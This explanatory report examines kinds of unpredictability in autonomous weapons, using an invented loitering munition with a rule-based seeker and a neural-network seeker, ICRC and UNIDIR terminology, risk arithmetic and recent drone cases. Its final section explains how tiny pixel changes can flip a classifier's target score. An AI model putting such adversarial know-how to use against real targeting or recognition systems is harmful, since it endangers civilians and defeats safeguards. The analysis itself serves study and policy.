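# Kinds of unpredictability in autonomous weapons and which ones machine learning adds

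## Autonomous weapons and what it means to predict one

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some, such as landmines, are old and simple, while others use cameras and computers to search for targets over a wide area. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. Critics regularly call them unpredictable, a word that covers several different problems. A soldier may not know which vehicle the weapon will hit. An engineer may not know how its software will respond to a vehicle under a camouflage net. Two weapons that behaved well in separate tests may behave unexpectedly when used together. Machine learning, which builds software from examples instead of written rules, affects each of these problems differently.

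The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the common mechanism of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After activation, the weapon's sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon strikes when the readings fit a target profile, a general pattern such as the shape, infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who launches the weapon therefore approves the profile but does not choose the individual target.

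This definition excludes a drone that flies itself but waits for a pilot to choose the target, a missile that locks on to something a person has already chosen, and software that only advises. It does not require the weapon to contain any artificial intelligence. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the ICRC cited a non-exhaustive survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 49 existing systems fitting the ICRC's definition, and noted that such weapons generally ran on simple rule-based software.

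Autonomy and intelligence are separate properties. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), define autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to determine the best course of action. By these definitions, a mine is highly autonomous but has no intelligence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that policymakers and machine learning researchers still poorly define the distinction between conventional and AI-powered autonomous weapons, and that existing treaties do not make it. Blurring this distinction leads people to attribute to machine learning uncertainty that is already present in a mine.

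### A seeker written by hand and a seeker trained on examples

The running example is an invented loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles while it searches and then dives on what it finds. A crew launches it to search a fixed area for armoured vehicles for one hour. Its seeker, the part that recognises targets, uses an infrared camera. Version A's seeker follows recognition rules that engineers wrote by hand, while version B's uses a neural network whose weights are fixed after training. The airframe, camera, warhead, search area and duration are the same in both, so any difference between them comes from the recognition software.

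Suppose version A's program finds warm patches in the image and estimates the size of each from the aircraft's altitude. It then checks whether each patch is 5 to 9 metres long and 1.5 to 3 times as long as it is wide, and whether its hottest point is near one end and at least 10 degrees warmer than the ground. If a patch passes every check, the aircraft dives. Real rule-based weapons follow the same logic. For example, the air defence systems that the ICRC describes fire when an incoming object moves within a set range of speeds and along a set trajectory.

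An engineer can work out on paper that version A will not strike a parked bus, because at 12 metres the bus is too long. The rules may still be bad. Version A would destroy a delivery van 6 metres long and 2.5 metres wide with a hot engine, because the van passes every check. But anyone who reads the rules with vans in mind can find that mistake before launch.

Version B uses a neural network instead of such rules. The network is a long chain of arithmetic that starts with the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these brightness values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and a last step converts the final total into a score between 0 and 1. In symbols, each layer turns its inputs x into max(0, Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights. A score above,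 say, 0.9 for "armoured vehicle" triggers the dive.

The weights start as random numbers and are adjusted by training rather than chosen individually by developers. In the common form, supervised learning, developers collect images and label each one as showing an armoured vehicle or not. A training program runs an image through the network, compares the score with the label and computes the error, L. It then shifts every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the scores mostly agree with the labels, and the developers check the network on images they kept out of training. The ICRC points out that it is hard to know when training is complete, and that developers can measure performance only against the test images they have, which cannot include every image the weapon might encounter.

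A frozen network's weights do not change after deployment. The ICRC calls this offline learning and reported in 2019 that most civilian applications worked this way, because mixing training with use led to more errors and failures. Some systems keep learning after deployment (online learning), so their behaviour can change with the data they receive. Version B is frozen to exclude this source of unpredictability from the comparison.

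A frozen network given the same image twice returns the same score, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. The ICRC uses "deterministic" to mean rule-based, which can wrongly suggest that learned software such as version B involves chance. Version B differs from version A in what people can work out beforehand. Version A's rules fit in a few sentences, while version B's weights may number in the millions, and no engineer can simply read off from them which images will score above 0.9.

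Developers cannot exhaustively test a munition that takes images as input, whether it uses a neural network or deterministic software. An infrared frame of 640 by 512 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of brightness, can take 256 to the power of 327,680 forms, a number about 789,000 digits long, and no one will test either version of the munition on all of them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) nevertheless contrasts neural networks with deterministic software because networks cannot be exhaustively tested under all conditions. The ICRC says of autonomous robots in general that developers cannot test every input, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tested.

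The framework's other two observations are more convincing: small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in a network's output, and typically no formal theory guarantees the network's behaviour. An engineer can reason about how version A will handle a frame it has never seen, because the same rules apply to every frame. With version B, the engineer must rely mostly on past tests and hope that the new frame resembles the old ones.

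### Reliability, process and outcome

The ICRC's 2019 report grew out of a June 2018 meeting with independent experts. The ICRC presented its main distinctions at the UN weapons talks in August 2019, and much of the later discussion uses its terms.

It begins by separating reliability from predictability. Reliability measures how often a system fails, while predictability measures how it will perform in a particular circumstance. If 5 munitions in every 100 fail to explode, the warhead is 95% reliable, but the crew can't tell from that figure which vehicles the other 95 will hit. A weapon can be reliable but unpredictable, carrying out its function every time with effects that nobody foresaw. It can also be predictable but unreliable, working in a way that everyone understands but breaking down constantly.

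The ICRC then distinguishes two senses of predictability. A weapon is predictable in the narrow sense if we know the process by which it functions and carries out its task, and in the broad sense if we know what will result from activating it in a particular circumstance. Version A is highly predictable in the narrow sense, since anyone can read its checks, but not in the broad sense, since the crew does not know whether an armoured vehicle will drive into the area, where it will be, or who will be standing next to it. The same is true of the ICRC's own examples, a landmine and a loitering weapon that homes in on radars.

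The ICRC concludes that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because the environment triggers them at a time and place the user does not know. It also concludes that complex control software, especially software that uses AI and machine learning, adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. If that is right, autonomous weapons would still be unpredictable in the broad sense under a ban on machine learning, and a ban on roaming weapons would not remove narrow unpredictability from the weapons still allowed.

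The claim holds up well but needs some qualification. The ICRC warns that extra sensors and more elaborate algorithms reduce predictability even when the software is entirely rule-based, so it does not limit narrow unpredictability to machine learning. Version A is easy to predict if it has four rules, but might not be if it has forty thousand and draws on three sensors.

Narrow unpredictability also adds to the broad kind. The ICRC treats knowledge of the process as one component of knowledge of the outcome, so any effect machine learning has on the predictability of the process also affects the predictability of the outcome. A crew that cannot say how version B will respond to a tractor is therefore less sure what will happen during the hour.

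The ICRC writes in one place that machine learning "may add" unpredictability, and in another that the functioning of deep neural networks is "neither predictable nor explainable". The weaker wording is better, because developers who have watched a network classify ten thousand test images correctly can predict a good deal about how it will classify similar images. They cannot predict much about how it will classify a different kind of image, and they may not know which kind they have.

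"Knowing the process" also conflates being able to predict what the software will do with being able to understand why it does it. A range officer who has seen many trials may predict version B's behavior quite well without knowing how it works inside. Only prediction is at issue here, not the second ability, which is called understandability and depends heavily on who is observing the system.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do, and it applies unpredictability to correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. If version B destroys a real tank that nobody knew was in the area, the strike is correct even though the crew did not predict it. Version A's strikes are wrong but entirely predictable if it destroys every delivery van of a certain size.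 Unpredictability is therefore a different objection from inaccuracy, although the two are often raised together in the debate.

A predictable weapon can therefore still be a terrible one. In remarks published as *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker asked what "predictability" requires and judged a focus on it "unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". The same speaker held that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, and blamed failures on the humans who should ensure that the machines carry out human intent. The question about meaning is fair, and answering it requires distinguishing between kinds of predictability. The doubt about outcomes goes too far, because a commander who does not know what a weapon will hit cannot steer it away from civilians, whatever the commander's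 intentions.

Autonomy makes the consequences of a bad forecast worse. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares an opaque learned system that advises a person with one that has authority to engage. If version B's network runs on a tablet and marks a tractor as a tank, the soldier holding the tablet has a chance to look again. Nobody has that chance when the same network runs in the munition, although it is no harder to predict there. The paper warns of mistaken engagements that are unforeseen and potentially unforeseeable.

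### Performance, actions and effects

A year after the ICRC's report, UNIDIR returned to the terminology in *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced a new study and noted that considerable ambiguity remained about what it means for an intelligent system to be "predictable". The study, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), divides predictability into three levels according to what someone is trying to predict.

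Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or on its training data. For example, if version B recognised 94% of armoured vehicles on a dry test range in summer, its technical predictability depends on how close it stays to 94% in conditions such as November fog. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate each action the system takes on a mission, such as where the munition turns and which vehicle it dives on. Outcome predictability is how well people can anticipate the effects of using the system, including who is hurt and what else is damaged.

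A system can be predictable at one level but not at another. Version B might achieve the same 94% in the field as on the range, and the crew would still have no idea which vehicle it will strike at twenty past the hour. Conversely, the crew of a munition with unreliable recognition software can predict that it will probably do nothing over an empty stretch of sea.

At the technical level, predictability depends heavily on how well the data a system receives match the data used to design it. In announcing a later study of data problems, UNIDIR (2021) wrote that an autonomous system needs accurate and relevant input without gaps, and that this input must resemble what its developers designed and tested it to handle. The harsh and adversarial conditions of war make each of these requirements harder to meet. Spazian and colleagues report from Holland Michel's study that people's ability to anticipate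 a system's actions and effects depends on many external factors, including their own capacity to understand the system and the character of its environment. They add that anticipating these actions and effects becomes inherently harder as the system and its environment grow more complex.

The ICRC's list of factors overlaps with this one. It includes the nature of the environment, the system's interaction with that environment and the complexity of the task, and it adds some factors that a commander can control. Limits on a mission's area and duration reduce unpredictability because they limit how much the surroundings can vary while the weapon is active. The running example has both kinds of limit, a fixed area and a single hour.

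Both institutions also reject the idea that predictability is a property of a device, like weight or range. The ICRC writes that it is not inherent in technical design, and UNIDIR's researchers write that it is neither static nor universally measurable. A manufacturer who says that version B "is predictable" has therefore said very little without specifying the place, the task and who is predicting.

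### Three kinds of unpredictability and a test to separate them

The ICRC's terms sort unpredictability by what a person fails to know, the process or the outcome. UNIDIR's terms sort it by what the person tries to foresee. This report sorts it by cause instead, because one must know the cause to tell whether machine learning is responsible. Situational uncertainty means that the user does not know when, where or against whom the weapon will strike, because the surroundings trigger it. Behavioural unpredictability means that it is hard to foresee what the weapon's own software will do in a given situation. An interaction effect is an outcome that several systems produce together and that testing any of them alone would not reveal.

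A test in three steps, on the model of a controlled experiment, separates them:

1. Keep the software and vary the scene. Send version A over the same area on a hundred different days. On some days it finds a column of tanks, on others a single vehicle beside a farmhouse, on most nothing. Its rules never changed, so the spread in results reflects situational uncertainty.
2. Keep the scene and vary or probe the software. Record one pass over one vehicle, ask the engineers to write down what the seeker will do, and then play it the recording. Do this with version A, with version B, and with a second copy of version B that the developers trained afresh. Wherever the written forecasts fail, the cause is behavioural unpredictability.
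3. Keep both and add other systems. Fly the munition over the same scene with a second munition beside it, or with an enemy jammer switched on. If the joint result is one that the separate tests gave no sign of, it is an interaction effect.

We can use invented numbers to show how the first two steps contribute to a forecast. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 30% chance that an armoured vehicle will come into the open during the hour, a 10% chance that only a farm tractor with a hot engine will, and a 60% chance that nothing will. Version A's rules select the armoured vehicle and reject the tractor, which at 4 metres is too short, so the chance of a strike is 30%. For version B, the engineers can estimate only from test records, which give a 95% chance of a strike if the armoured vehicle appears and 4% if the tractor does. The overall chance is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.04, or 28.9%.

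On those totals, the two versions look almost equally predictable. If a scout tells the crew exactly what is in the area, all of version A's uncertainty disappears, but version B still has a 5% chance of ignoring the tank or a 4% chance of killing the farmer. This remaining uncertainty is behavioural unpredictability. It exists because the engineers don't know how the network will respond to a particular frame, even though that response is already fixed.

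The scout also helps with harder cases, such as when snow falls overnight and the pattern of strikes changes. The changed scene suggests situational uncertainty, but the seeker may also be responding strangely to white ground. The test is whether an engineer who knew about the snow would have foreseen the response. The engineer would probably have foreseen version A's response, because its rule compares a vehicle's temperature with that of the ground, and anyone can work out the effect of colder ground. If version B's training images contained no snow, the engineer probably would not have foreseen its response. The snow then creates situational uncertainty for both crews, but reveals behavioural unpredictability only in version B.

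The older terms fit this classification, though not one to one.

| Kind | What the test changes | Nearest term in ICRC, 2019 | Nearest term in Holland Michel, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational uncertainty | The scene | Unpredictability in the broad sense, so far as the environment causes it | Low operational and outcome predictability |
| Behavioural unpredictability | The software | Unpredictability in the narrow sense | Low technical predictability, and low operational predictability even when the scene is known |
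| Interaction effect | The other systems present | No separate term; "emergent" behaviour in swarms | Mostly low outcome predictability |

Technical predictability does not quite fit the table because it concerns rates, while behavioural unpredictability can concern a single strike. A fall in recognition from 94% on the range to 70% in fog is behavioural unpredictability across many cases, provided that nobody who knew about the fog could have forecast the fall. The table has no row for reliability because failures can be predictable in aggregate, as when a crew knows the rate of dud warheads to a decimal place.

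Interaction effects have their own row because the other two steps of the test cannot reveal them. In 2025 the ICRC listed unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, including the enemy's, among the dangers to civilians. Spazian and colleagues describe hidden interactions that can set up feedback loops, and they think these may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. However, version A could also get into such a loop.

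The comparison is artificial in one respect, because both versions fly the same mission. Armies would be unlikely to pay for version B just to repeat what version A already does. The ICRC noted in 2019 that developers of complex control software are trying to raise the level of autonomy that people can tolerate for harder tasks in more complex environments. A commander who trusts version B to tell a tank from a bus may send it over a town for six hours, where nobody would have sent version A. Machine learning would then have increased the situational uncertainty too, through the commander's choice of mission.

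## Not knowing when, where or whom the weapon will strike

What the invented munition strikes depends on who drives through its search area during the hour. The ICRC (2021) centred its description of autonomous weapons on this gap in the user's knowledge, writing in its May position that the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or the precise time or place of the strike.

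In October 2025 the ICRC restated the point, adding who and what the strike will affect, and how. It also wrote that users "likely will not know" these things, which is more accurate than the unqualified 2021 statement because a user can know a target without choosing it. Sailors who switch on a ship's automatic gun when a single missile is approaching let the gun select the target, but they have a very good idea of what it will fire at. Conversely, an artillery crew may choose a building without knowing who is inside.

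Situational uncertainty covers the time of the strike, its place, the object that triggers it, and who else it affects. A user can know some of these and not others. Suppose a scout tells the crew that one tank is standing under a tree and that the rest of the area is empty. The crew now knows the place and the object, but not whether the munition will find the tank in the third minute or the fiftieth, or whether a farmer will have walked up to the tank by then. Who else the strike affects usually depends on the other three, since nobody can say who will be standing beside a vehicle without knowing which vehicle and when.

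### Mines, falling sensors, ship guns and radar hunters

Weapons with no machine learning in them show all four parts, in very different proportions.

A mine explodes in response to the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A soldier who buries an anti-vehicle mine with a pressure fuse knows to the metre where it will explode, but has almost no idea when. It could be the same afternoon or thirty years later. The soldier also doesn't know which vehicle will set it off, because the fuse responds to weight and a loaded school bus is as heavy as many military vehicles.

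A sensor-fused munition is a shell or bomb that releases a few small charges above the target area. As each charge falls, it scans the ground with infrared or radar sensors and fires downwards if it detects something that resembles an armoured vehicle. The search lasts seconds and covers an area perhaps a few hundred metres across, so the gunners know almost exactly when and roughly where the strike will happen, but not which of the vehicles parked there it will hit.

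A close-in weapon system joins a radar to a fast-firing gun, usually on a warship, and destroys missiles in the last seconds of their approach. The speed and course of an incoming object trigger it. When the crew switches it to automatic, they know that it will fire close to their own ship, probably at a missile, but not exactly when or in which direction. They can also watch the system and stop it, which the ICRC reports is usual for such guns. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about rare cases, such as a friendly aircraft whose approach looks like an attack, or stray rounds that land on another vessel.

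Users of radar-hunting munitions know much less in advance about what the weapon will strike and when. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe the Harpy, an Israeli design from the 1980s and 1990s for destroying air defence radars. Its user sets a loitering area and a list of radio frequency bands. The Harpy flies there, searches for a radar transmitting in one of those bands and dives on the signal. According to its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, it can stay in the air for nine hours. At launch the user knows the kind of target and the general area, but not which radar the Harpy will hit or when. The enemy's radar crew partly controls the timing, because the Harpy can break off its dive and go back to circling if they switch off their transmitter. Bode and Watts could not establish whether any army has used it in this autonomous mode.

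The same company's Harop looks much like the Harpy but carries a camera and a two-way data link, so an operator can pick the target from the video and call off the attack. The crew that launches a Harop may know as little about the eventual target as a Harpy crew, but somebody looks at the target before the strike. Bode and Watts do not classify most current loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, because they found that manufacturers advertise most of them as working this way. Even after a long search, the user is ignorant of the target at the moment of the strike only if nobody has checked what the weapon found.

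### The chance of striking the wrong truck

We can put a number on part of this uncertainty. Suppose that civilian trucks enter the munition's search area at random, on average r times an hour, that the search lasts T hours, and that each truck has a chance q of matching the target profile. Trucks that match then arrive at an average rate of rq per hour. Cut the search into n short slices. The chance of a matching truck in any one slice is about rqT/n, so the chance that none appears in the whole search is (1 − rqT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rTq) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one wrong match is what remains:

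P = 1 − exp(−rTq)

With six trucks an hour, a one-hour search and a 1% chance of a match per truck, P is 1 − exp(−0.06), or about 5.8%. If the search lasts half an hour, P falls to about 3%. Both figures are slightly too high, because a munition that has already dived on a tank cannot hit a truck.

For version A, the 1% is the share of local trucks that happen to pass its checks on length, shape and engine heat. An engineer with a list of the day's traffic could mark the trucks in danger, but knowing that P is 5.8% isn't enough to identify them. If a wrong strike happens, it is about equally likely at any minute of the hour.

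The formula assumes that trucks arrive independently, but in war they often do not. Suppose the same six trucks an hour come as one convoy of identical vehicles, on average once an hour. Either all six match the profile or none does, so the chance of at least one wrong match drops to about 1%. But if they do match, a crew that has launched six munitions could destroy the whole convoy. The expected number of wrong matches is 0.06 in both cases.

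A worse problem is that r may change after launch. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. If a nearby town empties and traffic rises from 6 trucks an hour to 60, P goes from 5.8% to 45%. A crew that sees a 10% chance of such an exodus should put its overall risk at 0.9 × 5.8% + 0.1 × 45%, or nearly 10%. A forecast based on yesterday's traffic would leave out the exodus, which accounts for more than 4 points of that risk.

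### Limits on time, area and target

The software affects only q in the formula, so anything that lowers r or T lowers the risk for version A, version B and a mine. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Search | Trucks per hour (r) | Hours (T) | Chance that a truck matches (q) | Chance of at least one wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6 | 1 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
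| Half the time | 6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.0% |
| Half the area, with half the traffic | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.0% |
| A target type that trucks rarely resemble | 6 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| No civilian traffic | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0% |

The ICRC recommends limits of all these kinds. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit the duration, area and number of strikes. Limiting the number matters because the risks accumulate. If a commander sends twenty munitions over twenty such areas, the chance of at least one wrong match rises from 5.8% for one munition over one area to about 70%.

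Limiting the target type can lower q at launch and help keep it from rising during the search. A merchant ship seldom has the sound, shape and course of a military submarine, so a weapon that responds only to submarines starts with a low q. A tank also remains a military vehicle throughout the day, whereas a truck that carries soldiers at noon may carry furniture at three, so a profile that fitted a legitimate target at launch can fit a civilian one before the search ends.

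States have written such limits into treaties for more than a century. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines limited T by banning unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The 1996 rules on landmines require fencing and monitoring, which lower r, and require some mines to switch themselves off after a set time, with a small allowance for failures. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if they carry fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target object and to destroy itself if it finds none.

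Time limits also reduce the chance of finding the target, which their supporters rarely mention. In the running example, the crew has a 30% chance of finding an armoured vehicle in an hour. If such vehicles also arrive at random, the chance in half an hour is only 16%. The danger to trucks falls by almost the same proportion, and two half-hour searches in a row carry the same total risk as one search of an hour. Splitting the search helps because the crew can look at the road before the second launch and cancel if it sees a column of refugees. Short searches therefore reduce situational uncertainty mostly by making the user update old information, and a rule that limited each flight but let crews relaunch without looking would achieve little. A limit on target type, by contrast, can reduce the danger to trucks without reducing the chance of finding a tank.

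### Comparison with an artillery shell

Artillery seems to be a counterexample to the view, common among critics, that this uncertainty separates autonomous weapons from all others. A gunner who fires at a crossroads does not know who will be there when the shell lands, and shells have always killed people nobody expected them to hit.

The usual answer is that the gunner still chose the aim point and the moment. The ICRC proposed a similar test in 2021, based on whether a person chooses the specific target. There is a real difference in how the harm comes about, since a shell lands near where the gunner aimed it whether or not a truck is there, while the munition dives because the truck is there.

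The difference in exposure can be large. Suppose the search area is 20 square kilometres and each truck takes ten minutes to cross it, so that on average one truck is inside at any moment. A shell that kills within 50 metres covers about one part in 2,500 of the area, so if it lands at a random point, the chance that a truck is within that radius is about 0.04%. The munition's 5.8% chance is about 150 times higher because the munition can reach a truck anywhere in the area at any time during the hour.

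By the same arithmetic, about 150 shells scattered over the area would endanger the trucks as much as the single munition does, and they would also endanger everyone on foot. The ICRC writes that autonomous weapons make the difficulties of anticipating and limiting an attack's effects worse "due to the process by which AWS function". That is true when the alternative is a person who looks at one target and fires at it, but not when the alternative is a barrage, although a commander who shells 20 square kilometres at random has hardly chosen a target either. In 2025 the ICRC said more carefully that the problems do not exist, or not to the same degree, with weapons whose user picks a specific target, time and place.

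The answer is weaker still for weapons with a long flight or a long delay, because a user who chooses the place and the moment still knows little about who else will be there. Suppose a cruise missile takes an hour to reach a bridge. Its user has chosen the bridge and knows the minute of impact, so three of the four parts of situational uncertainty are nearly absent, but the user still doesn't know who else will be on the bridge. If six trucks an hour use it and each spends thirty seconds on it, the chance that one is there at impact is about 5%, close to the figure for the loitering munition. A gun crew a few kilometres away could have an observer wait until the bridge was empty, but an hour's flight makes that observation useless unless somebody can still divert the missile. The same is true of a bomb on a twelve-hour timer.

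Moving targets cause a different difficulty because they can leave the aim point while the weapon is in flight. A warship at 30 knots covers about 14 kilometres in the fifteen minutes that a subsonic missile needs to fly 225 kilometres. Unless someone keeps sending it corrections, the missile must start searching for the ship when it reaches the aim point, and it may find another one. For this reason, the ICRC counts certain anti-ship missiles among the autonomous weapons already in service. Bode and Watts note that ordinary homing munitions have very little time and space in which to search, while loitering munitions have much more. The difference is one of degree, and r and T measure it better than the names do.

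On this account, autonomous weapons differ from other weapons because their users don't know which object will trigger the strike, and therefore don't know when or where it will happen. Users of most weapons that explode at a distance, autonomous or not, lack knowledge about bystanders.

### What learning changes

None of this uncertainty requires machine learning, as loitering munitions illustrate. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types from public sources and found references to AI in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Yet they concluded that sensor-based targeting, combined with increasing range and endurance, already appeared to have made it harder to foresee where, when and against whom armies use force. Their evidence comes largely from manufacturers' advertising, which is a poor guide to how soldiers operate a weapon but a better one to its range and endurance, the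 figures relevant here. They recommend limits on duration and area as well as a ban on machine learning in targeting functions.

Learning does alter q. Suppose version B's neural network tells trucks from armoured vehicles better than version A's rules do, and only 0.2% of trucks match. On the original mission, the chance of a wrong match then falls from 5.8% to 1.2%. A network worse than the rules would raise that chance.

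The larger effect comes from the missions that a lower q makes acceptable. Bode and Watts report that most target recognition software is rudimentary and reliably detects only large, distinct objects such as tanks and radar installations. This weakness has unofficially limited the types of target such weapons are used against. The limit also helps to explain how the Harpy could be designed to search unsupervised for nine hours, since very few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar. If a commander trusts version B with the earlier six-hour search over a town, and 40 trucks an hour pass at the improved q of 0.002, the chance of a wrong match is 1 − exp(−0.48), or 38%. The mission is more than six times as dangerous to trucks, even though the network is five times better than version A's rules.

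Cheap hardware has the same effect because it allows more searches. Bode and Watts put the price of the Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, at around $50,000, compared with about $32 million for certain variants of the Reaper drone. The latest evidence from Ukraine suggests that the computer needed for learned recognition adds little to a price that low.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone had no antenna for contact with an operator and flew in a group of about six. In the wreckage of these drones, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers with terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the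 petrol station and choose a target there by itself, such as a propane tank. A researcher quoted in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

The case involves less situational uncertainty than it seems to, because the operator had chosen the site and the drone was selecting from perhaps a handful of tanks within a few dozen metres. According to The Insider, the drone never reached its target because it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. The three people who died were bystanders, and a missile aimed at the same petrol station could have killed them too. But because the drone had no antenna, no operator could see them and turn it away. The case also shows that the range of targets is growing. Nobody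 would have expected the older recognition software that Bode and Watts describe to find propane tanks, which are civilian objects in most places.

A Ukrainian test left far more about the strike undetermined in advance. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports an account by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the drone maker Aero Center. In a one-off trial, quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found what he called a couple of dead Russian soldiers. The manufacturer is the only source, and nobody has said how often the quadcopters picked the wrong target. But if the account is right, the ICRC's October 2025 observation that armies use autonomous weapons, landmines aside, against objects and not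 people no longer holds.

An instruction to attack any target also removes most of the protection that a target profile gives. For a person who walks into the area, q is then close to 1, and safety depends almost entirely on r and T. If only one civilian enters every ten hours, the search lasts fifteen minutes and q is 0.9, the chance of a wrong match is still about 2%. Lost soldiers from the drones' own side also count towards r.

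Both armies have reasons to extend such searches, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal and doesn't need its own pilot. Meduza reports that Russia has tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and that Ukraine is testing its own systems that select targets independently in Crimea. It also reports that, until now, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to track targets that an operator had already picked. A recognition error in that role can spoil the attack on the chosen target, but when the same software selects the target, any vehicle or person in the search area could trigger an attack.

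## Why a fixed neural network can still surprise

Version B, the invented munition with a neural network, is not necessarily predictable just because its network is frozen. A manufacturer could argue that it is, from two premises that are nearly true: the network's weights do not change after it leaves the factory, and a network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.

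### The same frame twice

Fixed weights guarantee identical scores only if the hardware also does the arithmetic the same way. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer does the addition first, because it rounds the 1 away, and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units and can combine the partial sums in a different order from one run to the next. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for software that proves facts about neural networks, had a related problem in 2025, when a network's output for some inputs broke a rule on one type of hardware but not on another.

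These differences matter only very close to a threshold. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers allowed for them by checking outputs with a tolerance of 0.0001. If version B's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one frame in 5,000 would fall within 0.0001 of the 0.9 threshold for a dive. Engineers can also force a fixed order of addition, though this slows the computation. The first two steps of the argument are then true for practical purposes.

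A deterministic network can still surprise its crew because before launch they have only a description of the input, such as "a tractor, seen from the south at dusk", which fits an enormous number of different frames. Sensor noise alone makes two consecutive frames of a parked tractor differ in thousands of pixels, so in the field the network practically never receives the same input twice. Determinism does help an investigator afterwards. If the aircraft transmitted its last frame before it exploded, the investigator can feed that frame to a copy of the network and see the exact score that caused the dive.

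Both versions are deterministic, but Version A is easier to predict because its rules refer to lengths and temperatures, which an engineer would also use to describe a tractor. Version B calculates its score from pixel values, and no known formula turns a description of a tractor into that score. The scrambling functions that websites use to store passwords are an extreme case. They always turn the same password into the same string of characters, but nobody can say what the string will be without running the function. Neural networks are much less erratic, since similar frames usually get similar scores, but developers do not know all the exceptions.

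*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it after it fails. A crew that cannot call version B back can rely only on prediction. Determinism can also cause many weapons to repeat the same mistake. Scharre warns that many weapons of the same type could fail simultaneously if they share a flaw. Twenty human gunners might disagree about an odd-looking tractor, but twenty copies of version B that see it from much the same angle will probably all dive at it.

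### A boundary that developers know only at tested points

Mathematically, each of version B's frames is a point in a space with 327,680 dimensions, one for each pixel. Training divides that space into a region where the score exceeds 0.9 and a region where it does not. The developers do not draw the boundary themselves, and they know only which side of it their test frames are on.

The boundary may also depend on cues that nobody chose, because training strengthens whatever lowers the error on the labelled images. Suppose most of the tank images come from one army range, where the tanks stood on churned, sun-warmed earth. A network that responds partly to warm, bare ground would do well on those images and on test images from the same range. It might then give a tractor on a freshly ploughed field a higher score than a tank on grass. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust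 object detection with GenAI image editing*, use the term "visual shortcuts" for cues that work in the training images but not elsewhere. An engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no reason to test the network on ploughed fields.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that an ordinary picture can lie close to the boundary between two of a classifier's answers. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make an image classifier give a different answer, and found changes too faint for a person to notice. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered pictures.

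A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an influential explanation, that many tiny effects add up to a large one. Suppose that changing one pixel by one of its 256 levels shifts version B's score by 0.0000015 on average, and that these effects add. If each of the 327,680 pixels changes by one level in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 327,680 × 0.0000015, or about 0.49. A tank that scored 0.95 now scores 0.46, and the munition ignores it. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically shifts by √327,680 × 0.0000015, or less than 0.001.

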